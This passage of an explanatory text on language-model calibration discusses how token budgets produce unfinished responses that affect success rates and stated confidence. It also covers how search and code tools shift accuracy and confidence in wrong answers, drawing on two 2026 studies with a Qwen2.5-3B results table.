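Using the predictions to make decisions changes the policy again. In simulation, OpenVLA's success rate rose by 15% when the software sampled several actions and chose the one with the best predicted outcome. But the network had learned the original policy's value function, so its predictions would now tend to be too low. Similarly, a user who discards every answer below 60% confidence and asks again creates a new policy, whose success rate may be higher than the model's.

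### Token budgets

In the simulated robot tasks, an attempt that ran out of time counted as a failure. A language model can fail in the same way if it reaches a limit on the number of tokens before it gives an answer. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, therefore separate three outcomes. By any given budget, a response has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished. The success rate at that budget is

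P(correct within the budget) = P(finished within the budget) × P(correct, given that it finished)

Three responses from Qwen3-8B to the same problem illustrate the outcomes. The problem was to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic mistake and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

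With a budget of 2,000 tokens, one of these three responses would have finished, and it was correct. With a budget of 4,000, two would have finished, and one of them was correct. Accuracy among finished responses falls from 100% to 50%, but the share of all responses that succeed stays at one in three. A report that leaves out unfinished responses can therefore mislead readers about how the budget affects success.

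Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 2,787 mathematics questions from ten model configurations. The weaker configurations mostly failed by giving wrong answers. The stronger ones more often failed by running out of tokens. Gemma4-31B was an exception among the stronger ones, since it had the highest rate of correct answers and rarely reached the limit. For every configuration, the rate at which unfinished responses arrived at a correct answer rose early and then declined. For five of the ten, the rate of arriving at a wrong answer eventually exceeded the rate of arriving at a correct one. So the length of a response is some evidence about its chance of success, even before it contains an answer.

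A statistical model made these predictions from the question and the configuration, without using the language models' stated confidence. But unfinished responses also affect how to read stated confidence, because a model can't state its confidence in an answer it never gives. Suppose 80% of a model's responses finish and 90% of those are correct. Calibrated confidence stated after answering would average 0.9, while the success rate across all responses would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two match only if each unfinished response counts as a confidence of 0. Confidence stated before answering should already account for the risk of running out of tokens, but this is possible only if the model has some information about the token limit.

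### Tools

Tools can change both a model's success rate and its confidence, but not always together. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on factual questions, where the tool was web search, and on mathematics problems, where the tool was a program that runs Python code. They compared the model without tools, the model with instructions for using the tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use it. They measured average confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

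| Questions and tool | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, tool | Accuracy, tool and training | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, tool | Confidence when wrong, tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
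| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each tool gives. Search returns a mixture of relevant and irrelevant text, which can make a wrong answer look well supported. Code either runs or fails, and its result can contradict the model's reasoning.

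The evidence that search worsens calibration overall is weaker, because accuracy also changed. On Natural Questions, the trained search model was 0.07 more confident in its errors, but its accuracy was almost 28 percentage points higher. If its confidence was similar on the questions it answered correctly, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 0.72 to 0.52. On MATH-500, giving the model the code tool without training it to use the tool lowered its confidence in errors by 0.06 and its accuracy by 15 points, so the gap probably grew. Only the version trained to use code was clearly better on both counts. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, since every search test used factual questions and every code test used mathematics.

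Xuan and colleagues then trained search models with rewards for both accuracy and calibration, much as Damani and colleagues had done without tools. This reduced the ECE by up to 68% compared with the other methods they tested. The models were trained with a local search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the improvement carried over to noisier web search. That is encouraging because live search results can change from day to day even when the weights and prompt stay the same. Stating confidence after the search at least lets a model evaluate the results it received instead of having to predict them.
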